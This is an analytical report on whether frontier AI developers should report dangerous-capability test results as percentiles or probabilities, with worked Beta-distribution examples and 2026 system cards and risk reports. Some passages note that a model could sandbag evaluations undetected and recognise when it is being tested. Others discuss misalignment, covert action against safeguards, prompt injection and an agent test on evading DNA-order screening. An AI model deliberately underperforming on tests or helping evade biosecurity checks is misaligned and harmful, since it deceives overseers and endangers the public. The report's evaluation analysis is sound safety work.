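# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations as predictive distributions: does a single percentile suffice?

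## Point scores, predictive distributions and the readers of evaluation results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, run these tests before a release and sometimes during training. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. When a developer releases a new model, it publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that reports the tests and the company's safety decisions. The result of a test is usually a point score, a single number such as the share of tasks solved, with no statement of uncertainty.

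Forecasters in other fields often start from a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of a quantity nobody has yet observed, and then decide how much of it to show. In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, the statistician Adrian Raftery (2014) proposed that one number from the distribution is often the best summary for people who must act on it. He was considering forecasts about whales, weather and population. Whether his advice applies to AI depends on what a test score measures and how its readers intend to use it.

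### How a score comes to support a release decision

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of members' practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes several evaluation designs. In the simplest, testers check whether a new model scores lower than an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. A "bottleneck" assessment targets a skill that experts think keeps most people from doing serious damage, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. In the most realistic and most expensive design, a simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the real task, some with the model and some without. Testers then measure uplift, which is how much better the group with the model does.

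The results help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible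 Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Both companies define their thresholds by describing what a model could do for somebody, not by test scores. Anthropic concedes that it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Somebody therefore has to judge what share of which tasks a model must solve to count as having the described capability. The Frontier Model Forum counts this judgment among the hardest parts of a bottleneck assessment. Developers often set the required score at the level of human experts, or ask specialists what it should be and add a safety margin.

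A company may also have to act before it knows whether a model meets a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and began to require extra monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After further evaluations, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that the model met the threshold. For more than three weeks, the company was acting on a probability for which its August announcement gave no figure.

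### Twelve tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 tasks, each representing a step in a cyberattack, and has decided beforehand that a 40% success rate counts as reaching the threshold. The model solves 12 tasks, so its point score is 30%. Judged by that score alone, the model is safely below the threshold.

The margin of safety is uncertain because 40 tasks are a small sample of all the tasks the developer might have set. A model with a long-run success rate of 40% would still solve 12 or fewer in about 13% of such batches. The paper that introduces *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing test results, notes that an evaluation is an experiment and that its result, which people have mostly treated as an exact measurement, is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity.

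Turning the 12 successes into a distribution requires a prior, which is a starting assumption about the true success rate θ. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this approach for small evaluations and give the formula. After S successes in N independent tasks, θ follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. Here that is Beta(13, 29), whose height at each θ is proportional to θ¹²(1 − θ)²⁸. Its mean is 13/42, or 31.0%, slightly above the observed 30% because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure.

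Everything else can be read off this curve. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies, and the 95th percentile of Beta(13, 29) is 43.1%. An exceedance probability is the probability that a quantity is above a stated threshold. For a threshold of 40% it comes to 10.5%. (Anyone who wants to check this without special software can use a convenient identity: it equals the chance of 12 or fewer heads in 41 tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time.)

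So the point score is below the threshold and the 95th percentile is above it. A release committee that saw only the point score would see a gap of ten percentage points, while one that saw the 95th percentile could not clear the model at that level of caution, even though both numbers come from the same 12 successes. If the model had solved 120 of 400 tasks, the point score would still be 30%, but the 95th percentile would drop to about 34% and the chance of a true rate above 40% to less than one in ten thousand. A reader who has only "30%" cannot tell the two situations apart.

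The percentile and the exceedance probability give the same verdict, because the 95th percentile is above the threshold exactly when the exceedance probability is more than 5%. The verdict therefore depends largely on which percentile the committee uses. In the example, the 85th percentile is about 38%, so a committee using it would clear the model. Statistics cannot settle which percentile is right, because the choice depends on how much risk of a wrong clearance the committee will accept.

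The range from the 5th percentile to the 95th, 19.9% to 43.1%, is a 90% credible interval, which means that, given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 90% probability of lying inside it. People often read a confidence interval the same way, but a 95% confidence interval is one produced by a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Bowyer and colleagues used simulated evaluations to test the textbook confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem and extends about two standard errors either side of the score. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The method breaks down when a model fails every task, a common and welcome result in this field, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The Beta formula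 handles this case more sensibly, giving a 95th percentile of about 7% after 0 successes in 40 tasks.

A credible interval describes the true rate, which is an average over endlessly many tasks. Predicting the result of the next test requires a prediction interval, which is wider and is expected to contain a future observation with a stated probability. An evaluator can build one for a fresh batch of 40 similar tasks by repeatedly drawing a rate from Beta(13, 29) and then a number of successes at that rate. Chance variation within the batch contributes a standard deviation of about 2.9 tasks, and uncertainty about the true rate contributes about 2.8. The combined standard deviation is about 4 tasks.

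| Quantity | Average | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate on tasks of this kind | 31.0% | 19.9% | 43.1% | 10.5% |
| Tasks solved in a fresh batch of 40 | 12.4 | 6 | 19 | 21.7% |

A score of 19 out of 40 is 47.5%, which is further above the threshold than the 95th percentile for the true rate. If a developer repeats the evaluation with new tasks, the chance of a score of 16 or more is about one in five, although the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold is only about one in ten.

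These figures rest on two assumptions that make the test look more informative than it is. The first is that the 40 tasks are independent. If they came in 20 pairs so alike that the model solved both members or neither, the evidence would amount to 6 successes out of 20, and the exceedance probability would rise from 10.5% to about 20%. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters made intervals unreliable, and many evaluations contain several questions about the same document or computer system. The second assumption is that the elicitation was adequate, meaning that the testers' prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts brought out the model's full ability. A model that solves 12 tasks with poor tools may solve 20 with better ones. Beta(13, 29) does not allow for this, so when elicitation is weak it understates the danger.

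### What the distribution is a distribution of

"The 95th percentile is 43%" is meaningless without specifying the quantity. A dangerous-capability evaluation has at least three possible quantities, and the same test result gives a different percentile for each.

Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks and testers want to predict its score on a rerun of the same tasks. Language models give varying answers to the same question, so the score may change. How much it could change depends on how consistently the model solves or fails each task, which a single run cannot show. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 28, every rerun gives 12, and the 95th percentile is 12. If every task has the same unknown chance of success, independently on each run, the rerun score is as uncertain as the score on 40 new tasks, and the 95th percentile is 19. Most models presumably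 fall somewhere between, and testers can find out where by running each task several times.

Another candidate is success on new tasks of the same kind, the quantity in the table above. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centres on the distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the test, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The team tested 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. A group of models averaged roughly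 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual fallacy questions, so a rerun would move the table score less.

For a safety decision, generalized accuracy is nearly always the more relevant of the two, because an attacker will not be limited to the developer's 40 tasks.

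The third candidate is harm, or uplift, in the world, which is what the thresholds concern. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. One could imagine a predictive distribution for the damage that a model's release would add over a year, and the probability that it exceeds OpenAI's bar. But the 12 successes would be only one input. The Frontier Model Forum describes a calculation that combines a measure of uplift with the number of people who might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success outside the laboratory. In April 2025 the Forum saw no consensus on a method and called the step from even the most realistic simulation to real-world risk "fundamentally difficult". A distribution for harm would be far wider than Beta(13, 29), and most of the extra width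 would come from judgement rather than test data.

Evaluators may be tempted to report a percentile for success on similar tasks, which is easy to compute, and let readers mistake it for a percentile for the quantity that matters. A point score can cause the same confusion, but a percentile may make it worse because it suggests that someone has already accounted for the uncertainty.

### Raftery's advice and the readers he had in mind

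Raftery hedges his recommendation. He writes that percentiles of the predictive distribution and probabilities of adverse events "seem often to be the best way" to summarise a probabilistic forecast, and that the forecaster should reduce the summary to a single percentile "if appropriate". The adverse-event probability is usually an exceedance probability, such as the chance of winds above a certain speed. He was generalising from five problems he had worked on, including the international quota for hunting bowhead whales, where officials acted on a 5th percentile. A low percentile was cautious there because the danger lay in overestimating how many whales the stock could spare, whereas for a dangerous capability the cautious choice is a high percentile.

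His first reason is cognitive load. People have limited attention, and adding a range to a best estimate gives them three numbers to keep in mind instead of one. A single percentile takes no more effort to read than a point score, but it has caution built in.

A second reason concerns responsibility. Raftery observed that when the forecaster and the decision-maker are different people, the decision-maker may want to push responsibility for the decision onto the forecaster, which is harder to do with a range than with one number. An agreed percentile provides one number while keeping the uncertainty in the calculation. AI companies fit this description, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that most separate the people who run assessments from those who develop the models, and that some also separate assessors from final decision-makers. But shifting responsibility is also a drawback here,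 because if the testers choose between the 85th and the 95th percentile, they in effect decide whether the model in the example is released, instead of the executives whose job is to accept the remaining risk. Having the decision-makers fix the percentile before anyone sees the result would avoid this.

The remaining consideration, calibration, is closer to a precondition. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten. Raftery regarded this as necessary for trust, and he drew on experiments with readers of weather forecasts. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day. An AI developer could check it for the success rate by setting fresh batches of tasks and counting how often the results fall inside the prediction interval. There is no comparable record for catastrophic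 harm, so Raftery's case for the single percentile is strongest for the success rate, even though catastrophic harm matters more.

When his own department had to decide how many doctoral students to admit, he computed a distribution for each possible number of offers and gave the head of department a table with five percentiles for each. He sorted users into five types according to what they do with a forecast, and his advice to reduce the load did not mean that every user needs the same single number.

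Pairing Raftery's five types with readers of evaluation results is this report's extrapolation, since Raftery did not write about AI. Other pairings are possible.

A low-stakes user loses little from a wrong forecast, or loses about as much from an error in one direction as in the other. Raftery's example is a person choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt. A similar reader of evaluation results is an ordinary customer who wants help with letters or spreadsheets and looks at the system card, if at all, only to check that someone ran the tests. The point score of 30% is enough for this reader. A single percentile would add nothing, and it might mislead a customer who took its value, 43%, for the model's actual score.

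General assessors, such as outside reviewers, want to know how good the forecast is as a whole, often so they can improve it. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of its risk reports judge whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Such readers need the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, the way the tasks cluster and the resulting distribution. Given only a 95th percentile of 43%, a reviewer could not tell a small test of a weak model from a large test of a stronger one.

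A change assessor asks whether a new measurement is out of line with expectations. Raftery had in mind health officials who monitor HIV prevalence and need to know when an increase is larger than normal variation. People who follow trends in AI capability, inside or outside the companies, ask the same question about each new model. Suppose the successor to the model in the example solves 16 of 40 fresh tasks. The score has risen from 30% to 40% and reached the threshold, but a model with no improvement would do at least that well more than one time in five. The probability that such a model would solve 20 or more is just under 5%, so the 95th percentile for a fresh batch, 19, is a usable alarm level for this reader. The 95th percentile for the true rate would set off too many false alarms. The point score alone can't show whether the change is larger than normal variation. *evalci* gives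 a practical example, a reanalysis of one public comparison of models in which a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Testers can do better by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which removes some of the chance variation.

The fourth type, the risk avoider, wants to keep the chance of a bad outcome below an acceptable level. A single percentile suits this type of user better than the others. Release committees and regulators roughly fit the description, since they hold a model back or demand stronger safeguards unless the probability that it has crossed the threshold is small. In the example, "the 95th percentile is 43% and the threshold is 40%" gives such a committee what it needs in one line, as does "there is an 11% chance that the true rate is above 40%". The second wording may be better, because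 it shows how close the call was and lets a regulator with a stricter standard than the company's apply it without asking for new numbers. With either wording, the committee must still judge whether a 40% success rate on these tasks was a good proxy for the capability threshold.

Finally, decision theorists can state the loss from each possible error and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Raftery thought them rare, because most people do not know their own loss functions and agreement is hard when the losses are of different kinds, such as money and lives. He conceded that their approach might apply more widely than he had supposed, since a percentile is the best single forecast whenever the loss from an overestimate is a fixed multiple of the loss from an underestimate of the same size. His clearest examples were firms whose gains and losses are all in money. Among readers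 of evaluations, an insurer covering a developer, or a developer's customers, against claims fits that description. The insurer's premium depends on the average claim, including the rare enormous ones. The success rate on 40 tasks is of little use for setting it without a model linking that rate to losses. Even a 95th percentile of the losses themselves would not be enough, since two policies can share that percentile while the worst 5% of outcomes cost a hundred times more under one than under the other.

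## What system cards and risk reports print, and what reporting standards ask for

In the autumn 2026 system cards, developers state their conclusions about dangerous capabilities in words and give the scores as supporting evidence, so readers have to start with the wording to judge how sure a developer is.

### Conclusions in words

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" chemical and biological weapons capabilities. Anthropic defined both terms in its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop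 a new weapon.

Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about both thresholds but handles it differently for each. For CB-1, it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model qualifies, so it assumes the model does and applies the matching safeguards. For CB-2, its conclusion about Opus 5.5 rests largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. That uncertainty carries over to any model that Anthropic clears by comparison with Mythos 5.1.

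So a modest probability is apparently enough for Anthropic to treat a model as above the first threshold, but not the second. This may be reasonable, since the two levels involve different kinds of harm and safeguards of different cost. Reporting an exceedance probability for each threshold, rather than "some uncertainty", would show outside readers how high a probability Anthropic requires.

For the automation of AI research, unlike for weapons, part of the conclusion involves a threshold on a numerical scale. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. That statement is compatible with a precise estimate of 1.2 times the old pace and with an imprecise estimate of 1.8 times, and only the second would be a cause for concern. A 95th percentile for the speed-up would have a clear meaning here.

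Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the testing over ten business days, using five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" is therefore a fair description, but a hurried reader could take it for independent confirmation.

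OpenAI comes closer to tying its tests to its thresholds. The table of contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists separate groups of biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds, along with some "informational" assessments. In the cybersecurity heading, OpenAI claims only that the tests "inform the assessment" of Critical capabilities. Its conclusions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are categorical: both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, while only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

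Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, noticed that scores had fallen slightly on the High-level biology tests and risen slightly on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". This is a rough probability, and he had to form it himself even after reading the card closely.

In August, before settling Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, based on expert opinion and a few days' test results. Ruling something out means putting its probability below some level, which the announcement does not specify.

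### An outside tester's scores

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published a summary on December 2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the first variant tested a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times for each model. It excluded questions that the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

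The test has 322 questions. Averaging over ten runs removes most of the variation in the model's answers from run to run, but not the variation from the choice of questions. If the model answered all 322 and they are independent draws from the wider field, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 66%.

This interval hardly matters for a comparison with human experts, because all of it is more than 30 points above the baseline. It matters more for a comparison with the previous model. SecureBio puts GPT-6.2 Astra roughly three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, a gap that the choice of questions could easily produce if each model had taken a different test. They took the same test, so a question-by-question comparison could still find a real difference in favour of the newer model. The pre-release variants of GPT-6.2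 Astra, which shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards, ranged from about 59% to 62%. SecureBio cautiously interprets its results as mixed changes without a distinct step up in capability, and these figures support that interpretation.

A second test measured whether a model, working as an agent, could help someone evade DNA manufacturers' screening of orders. A variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra. Readers need the number of tasks and runs to judge whether this difference is meaningful, and SecureBio refers them to its full technical report for those details.

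The more consequential finding concerned refusals. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, earlier models had refused every request in the screening test, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards had also refused every request. An interval around the capability score, however carefully computed, would not have shown that refusals could fall from 100% to 2% between models. Anyone forecasting how much help a malicious user could obtain would need a distribution that covers both the model's knowledge and the chance that a layer of protection fails.

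OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September predecessor of the GPT-6.2 card, gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI also describes a decline on one image test as not statistically significant. These tests concern safeguards and behaviour, but OpenAI could easily do the same for capability tests.

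The card also describes several problems that statistical intervals don't capture. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. This is a problem for Raftery's change assessor, who needs to compare them. In September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. When its researchers pushed the model to underperform deliberately (sandbagging), it could do so undetected. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model holds back during a capability test, its score will be too low, and adding more tasks will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

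### Twelve simulated attacks out of twelve

Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card Google published in October 2026, solved 12 of 12 simulated cyberattacks, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. With the uniform prior of the earlier example, 12 successes and no failures give the distribution Beta(13, 1), so the probability that the true success rate is below θ is θ¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 5th percentile, θ = 0.05^(1/13), or about 79%.

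There is thus about a one in four chance that the true rate is below 90%. If Google set 12 new attacks of the same kind, the probability of another perfect score would be 13/25, or 52%.

A rule requiring every developer to publish the 95th percentile would have added nothing to the point score here, because that percentile is 99.6% and the score is already near the test's maximum. The 95th percentile is normally the cautious choice for a dangerous capability, but the 5th is more informative for this result, since it shows whether the evidence is strong enough to say that the capability is present.

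All of these figures assume that the 12 attacks are independent, which has a precise meaning: once the model's true rate is known, success on one attack says nothing further about success on another. Suppose instead that several attacks relied on the same flaw or ran on near-identical networks. As with the paired tasks in the earlier example, if the model solves either every member of such a family or none, the number of families takes the place of the number of attacks:

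| How the 12 attacks are related | Effective result | 5th percentile of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12 of 12 | 79% |
| Six pairs | 6 of 6 | 65% |
| Four groups of three | 4 of 4 | 55% |
| One family | 1 of 1 | 22% |

Real attacks presumably fall between these rows. Evaluators who know how the attacks were built could say roughly where, but a reader without that information cannot choose between 79% and 55%.

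The independence assumption also applies when generalizing from the test to the real world, because the calculation treats the 12 attacks as a random sample of the attacks that matter. If evaluators chose them because they were easy to simulate or grade, the percentile describes only attacks of that kind.

Google builds caution into its assessments another way, by setting alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro defines those levels as ones at which a model may, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In a comparison of developers' reporting, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described a model that had reached neither of two cyber levels but had crossed the alert threshold for one of them. The tests behind that finding included a set of eight challenges covering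 four skills, such as reconnaissance and tool development, so each challenge solved moves the score on that set by 12.5 percentage points.

An alert threshold can lead to the same decisions as a percentile. In the earlier example, with 40 tasks and a threshold of 40%, a model that solved 10 tasks would have a 2.7% chance of a true rate above the threshold, and one that solved 11 would have a 5.7% chance. An alert at 11 tasks, or 27.5%, is therefore equivalent to requiring the 95th percentile to be below 40%. But a fixed alert level doesn't adjust for the number of tasks. With 400 tasks, a model could score up to about 36% and still pass the percentile rule, so an alert at 27.5% would be far too low.

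### How several attempts move a score

Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts the model gets. On one of Google DeepMind's measures of AI research ability, the score was about 0.15 on the stricter count and about 0.72, nearly five times as high, when the evaluators counted several attempts.

Repeated attempts can produce a jump of this size. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of passing each task on any one attempt, independently of its other attempts. Its chance of passing a task at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.85ᵏ, which reaches 73% at eight attempts. If the score measures quality rather than pass or fail, the arithmetic is different, but taking the best of several results still raises the score. In practice, attempts are rarely independent because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries, so the success rate levels off below 100%.

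A perfect score can hide the same effect. A model that solved each simulated attack on only 30% of attempts would solve all 12 about 71% of the time if it had ten attempts at each.

Whether to count success on the first attempt or within several attempts depends on the threat. Someone looking for a software flaw can easily try again and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so the higher score, which allows several attempts, is closer to the truth. The first attempt matters most where a failure alerts the victim or uses up scarce material. The developer should report the number of attempts with either score, and with any percentile, because a 95th percentile for single attempts could be far below the median for ten.

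For jailbreaks, OpenAI publishes a curve showing how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts increases. This is worth copying because single-attempt rates in this area can look reassuring even when repeated attempts are likely to succeed. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists the attack on 99.79% of queries. If attempts were independent and equally hard to resist, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

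### "Somewhat unlikely" and "low"

Companies use verbal probabilities when there is no test score for the quantity of interest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the overall risk from all its models. One of its central claims about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims rate such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with training processes designed to go wrong, "somewhat unlikely" based on an examination of the models' own training, and "unlikely" based on the assessment of the finished models.

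Two judgments of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" can combine into "very unlikely" if the lines of evidence behind them are independent. Take "somewhat unlikely" as 35% and "unlikely" as 20%, and suppose that each is the probability a person who began at even odds would reach from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply, and the combined probability is about 1.8%. If all four are largely the same evidence, it stays near 20%. The interpretation of the 12-out-of-12 result also depended on independence, but the condition is much harder to see when judgments are given in words. Much of the evidence about misalignment comes from similar models that one company trained in similar ways, so full independence is hard to believe.

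The ambiguity of these words grows when several claims are combined. For unknown pervasive misalignment to lead to catastrophe through covert action, the misalignment must exist ("very unlikely"), the model must have strong covert capabilities ("unlikely") and the safeguards must fail (Anthropic considers harm of this kind "somewhat likely to be mitigated"). A strict reader might put these probabilities at 1%, 10% and 30%, for a combined 0.03%. A looser reader might choose 10%, 30% and 45%, for a combined 1.35%, which is 45 times as high. Both readers use the words in ordinary ways, but they also treat the three conditions as independent, although a model capable of covert action is presumably better at defeating safeguards.

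In an earlier risk report, Anthropic instead explained "very unlikely" by example. It would apply the phrase to a certain kind of impact if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Readers can learn from such examples what evidence would change the company's mind, which they couldn't learn from a percentage alone, but they still have no number to multiply by other probabilities.

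Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in the August report, which covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In between, Anthropic's report on a model called Mythos Preview described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label alone didn't show that increase, so Anthropic had to add it in words. The rating was still "very low" in the system card for Opus 5 on July 24.

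Anthropic attributes the August change to increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A high percentile responds to uncertainty in the same way, since widening a distribution raises its 95th percentile even if the central estimate stays the same. The company seems to be changing its label partly in response to how much it doesn't know, much as Raftery would recommend, but without a scale that would let others measure the change.

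The opposite happened with automated research. The rating stayed at "low", so comparing only the ratings would not show that Anthropic had become less confident in it. Its confidence fell because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies this as one of the real changes in the 186-page report.

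The August report also disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic later revised its rating for known weapons. Any percentile it had computed from test results during those eleven months would have been too low, because no capability test could have caught the lapse.

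### Agreement with the verdict, doubts about the case

In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It still judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

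The two October findings are compatible, because two people can share a best guess and disagree about how far the truth might lie from it. Anthropic and METR could both call the risk "low", but if each had published a 95th percentile for it, the gap between them would probably have been clear.

Perhaps more damagingly, METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the risk is high, and that the assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If it also returns "low" in 60% of the cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the 10% only to 6.6%. If it missed just one high risk in ten, a "low" result would reduce the 10% to 1.2%. The report would print "low" in both cases, so readers also need to know how often the method misses a high risk. Neither a point score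 nor a percentile provides that rate, unless whoever computed the percentile allowed for such misses.

### What the standards require

The reporting standard closest to this subject is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga, Samira Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), which covers chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. Under STREAM, developers should describe the test items and scoring, the elicitation, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty of the results and any human baseline. They should also explain how the results bear on whether the model has the capability of concern. An interval satisfies the uncertainty requirement, and STREAM does not require a percentile or a predictive distribution.

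This may matter little for statistical uncertainty, because a reader who knows the number of tasks, the number of successes and roughly how the tasks cluster can compute any percentile in a minute, as with the 12 attacks. But readers cannot reconstruct uncertainty about elicitation or sandbagging in this way, so the developer's own estimate of it would be useful.

The NIST guidance on statistical models distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, so a careful evaluator has to say which of the two an interval covers. The guidance does not specify how a developer should express the probability of harm.

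The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be quantitative or qualitative, and signatories may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form. The Code therefore permits a distribution but does not require one. A label such as "moderate" is also acceptable, as is the entry "unlikely" in a table that pairs likelihood with impact. Anthropic, which has its own framework for complying with the Code, can write "low" and "somewhat unlikely" without departing from the Code's measure on risk estimation.

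The Code comes closer to Raftery's idea in its rules on accepting risk. Signatories must leave a safety margin that accounts for the limits of their assessments, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability. One way to set this margin is to use a high percentile, which has the advantage of basing the margin's size on a stated probability, but a company may also set it by judgement.

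SecureBio, an outside tester, aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report reviews its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against that standard. Such checklists make it easier to find the information needed to compute a predictive distribution. The Future of Life Institute credits developers for disclosing their test environment, baselines and quantitative metrics, all of which a reader needs for this. But a developer can disclose all of these without saying how likely it is that its model has crossed a threshold.

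### The case for overall judgement

Developers have reasons for not basing decisions on a number alone. Anthropic uses automated tests, uplift trials, red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) by outside experts, and third-party assessments, and it evaluates several versions of a model during training as well as the final one. There is no agreed formula for combining such different kinds of evidence, such as a test score and a virologist's opinion of the same model.

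Claude Opus 5, for example, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded, from additional evidence, that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. If that is right, a rule based on the automated scores would have ranked the two models incorrectly. Using a 95th percentile computed from the same scores would have led to the same error while making the ranking look more rigorous.

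It can also make sense to call a single weakness "disqualifying". Suppose that developing a weapon takes five stages, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at four of them and 5% of the time at the fifth. Its average success rate is 77%, but if it needs all five stages and they are independent, its chance of completing the project is about 4%. An expert who sees the weak stage will rightly rate the model much lower than the average suggests, until someone can get help with that stage elsewhere.

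Anthropic also argues that once a company already applies the safeguards a threshold calls for, determining exactly whether the model has crossed it matters less, and the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but it suits the release committee better than outside assessors, who may want to know how quickly capabilities are growing whatever safeguards are in place.

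These arguments count against a mechanical rule based on one test, but much less against stating the judgement as a probability. The experts who conclude "with some uncertainty" that a model falls short of CB-2 could say whether they mean a 5% or a 30% chance that they are wrong, and a company could record the figure even if it preferred not to publish it. Anthropic's August report also updated the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. When a threshold changes, an old exceedance probability must be recalculated, while a percentile on a stable scale can be compared directly with the new threshold. Outsiders can do neither if the company reports only a verbal verdict.

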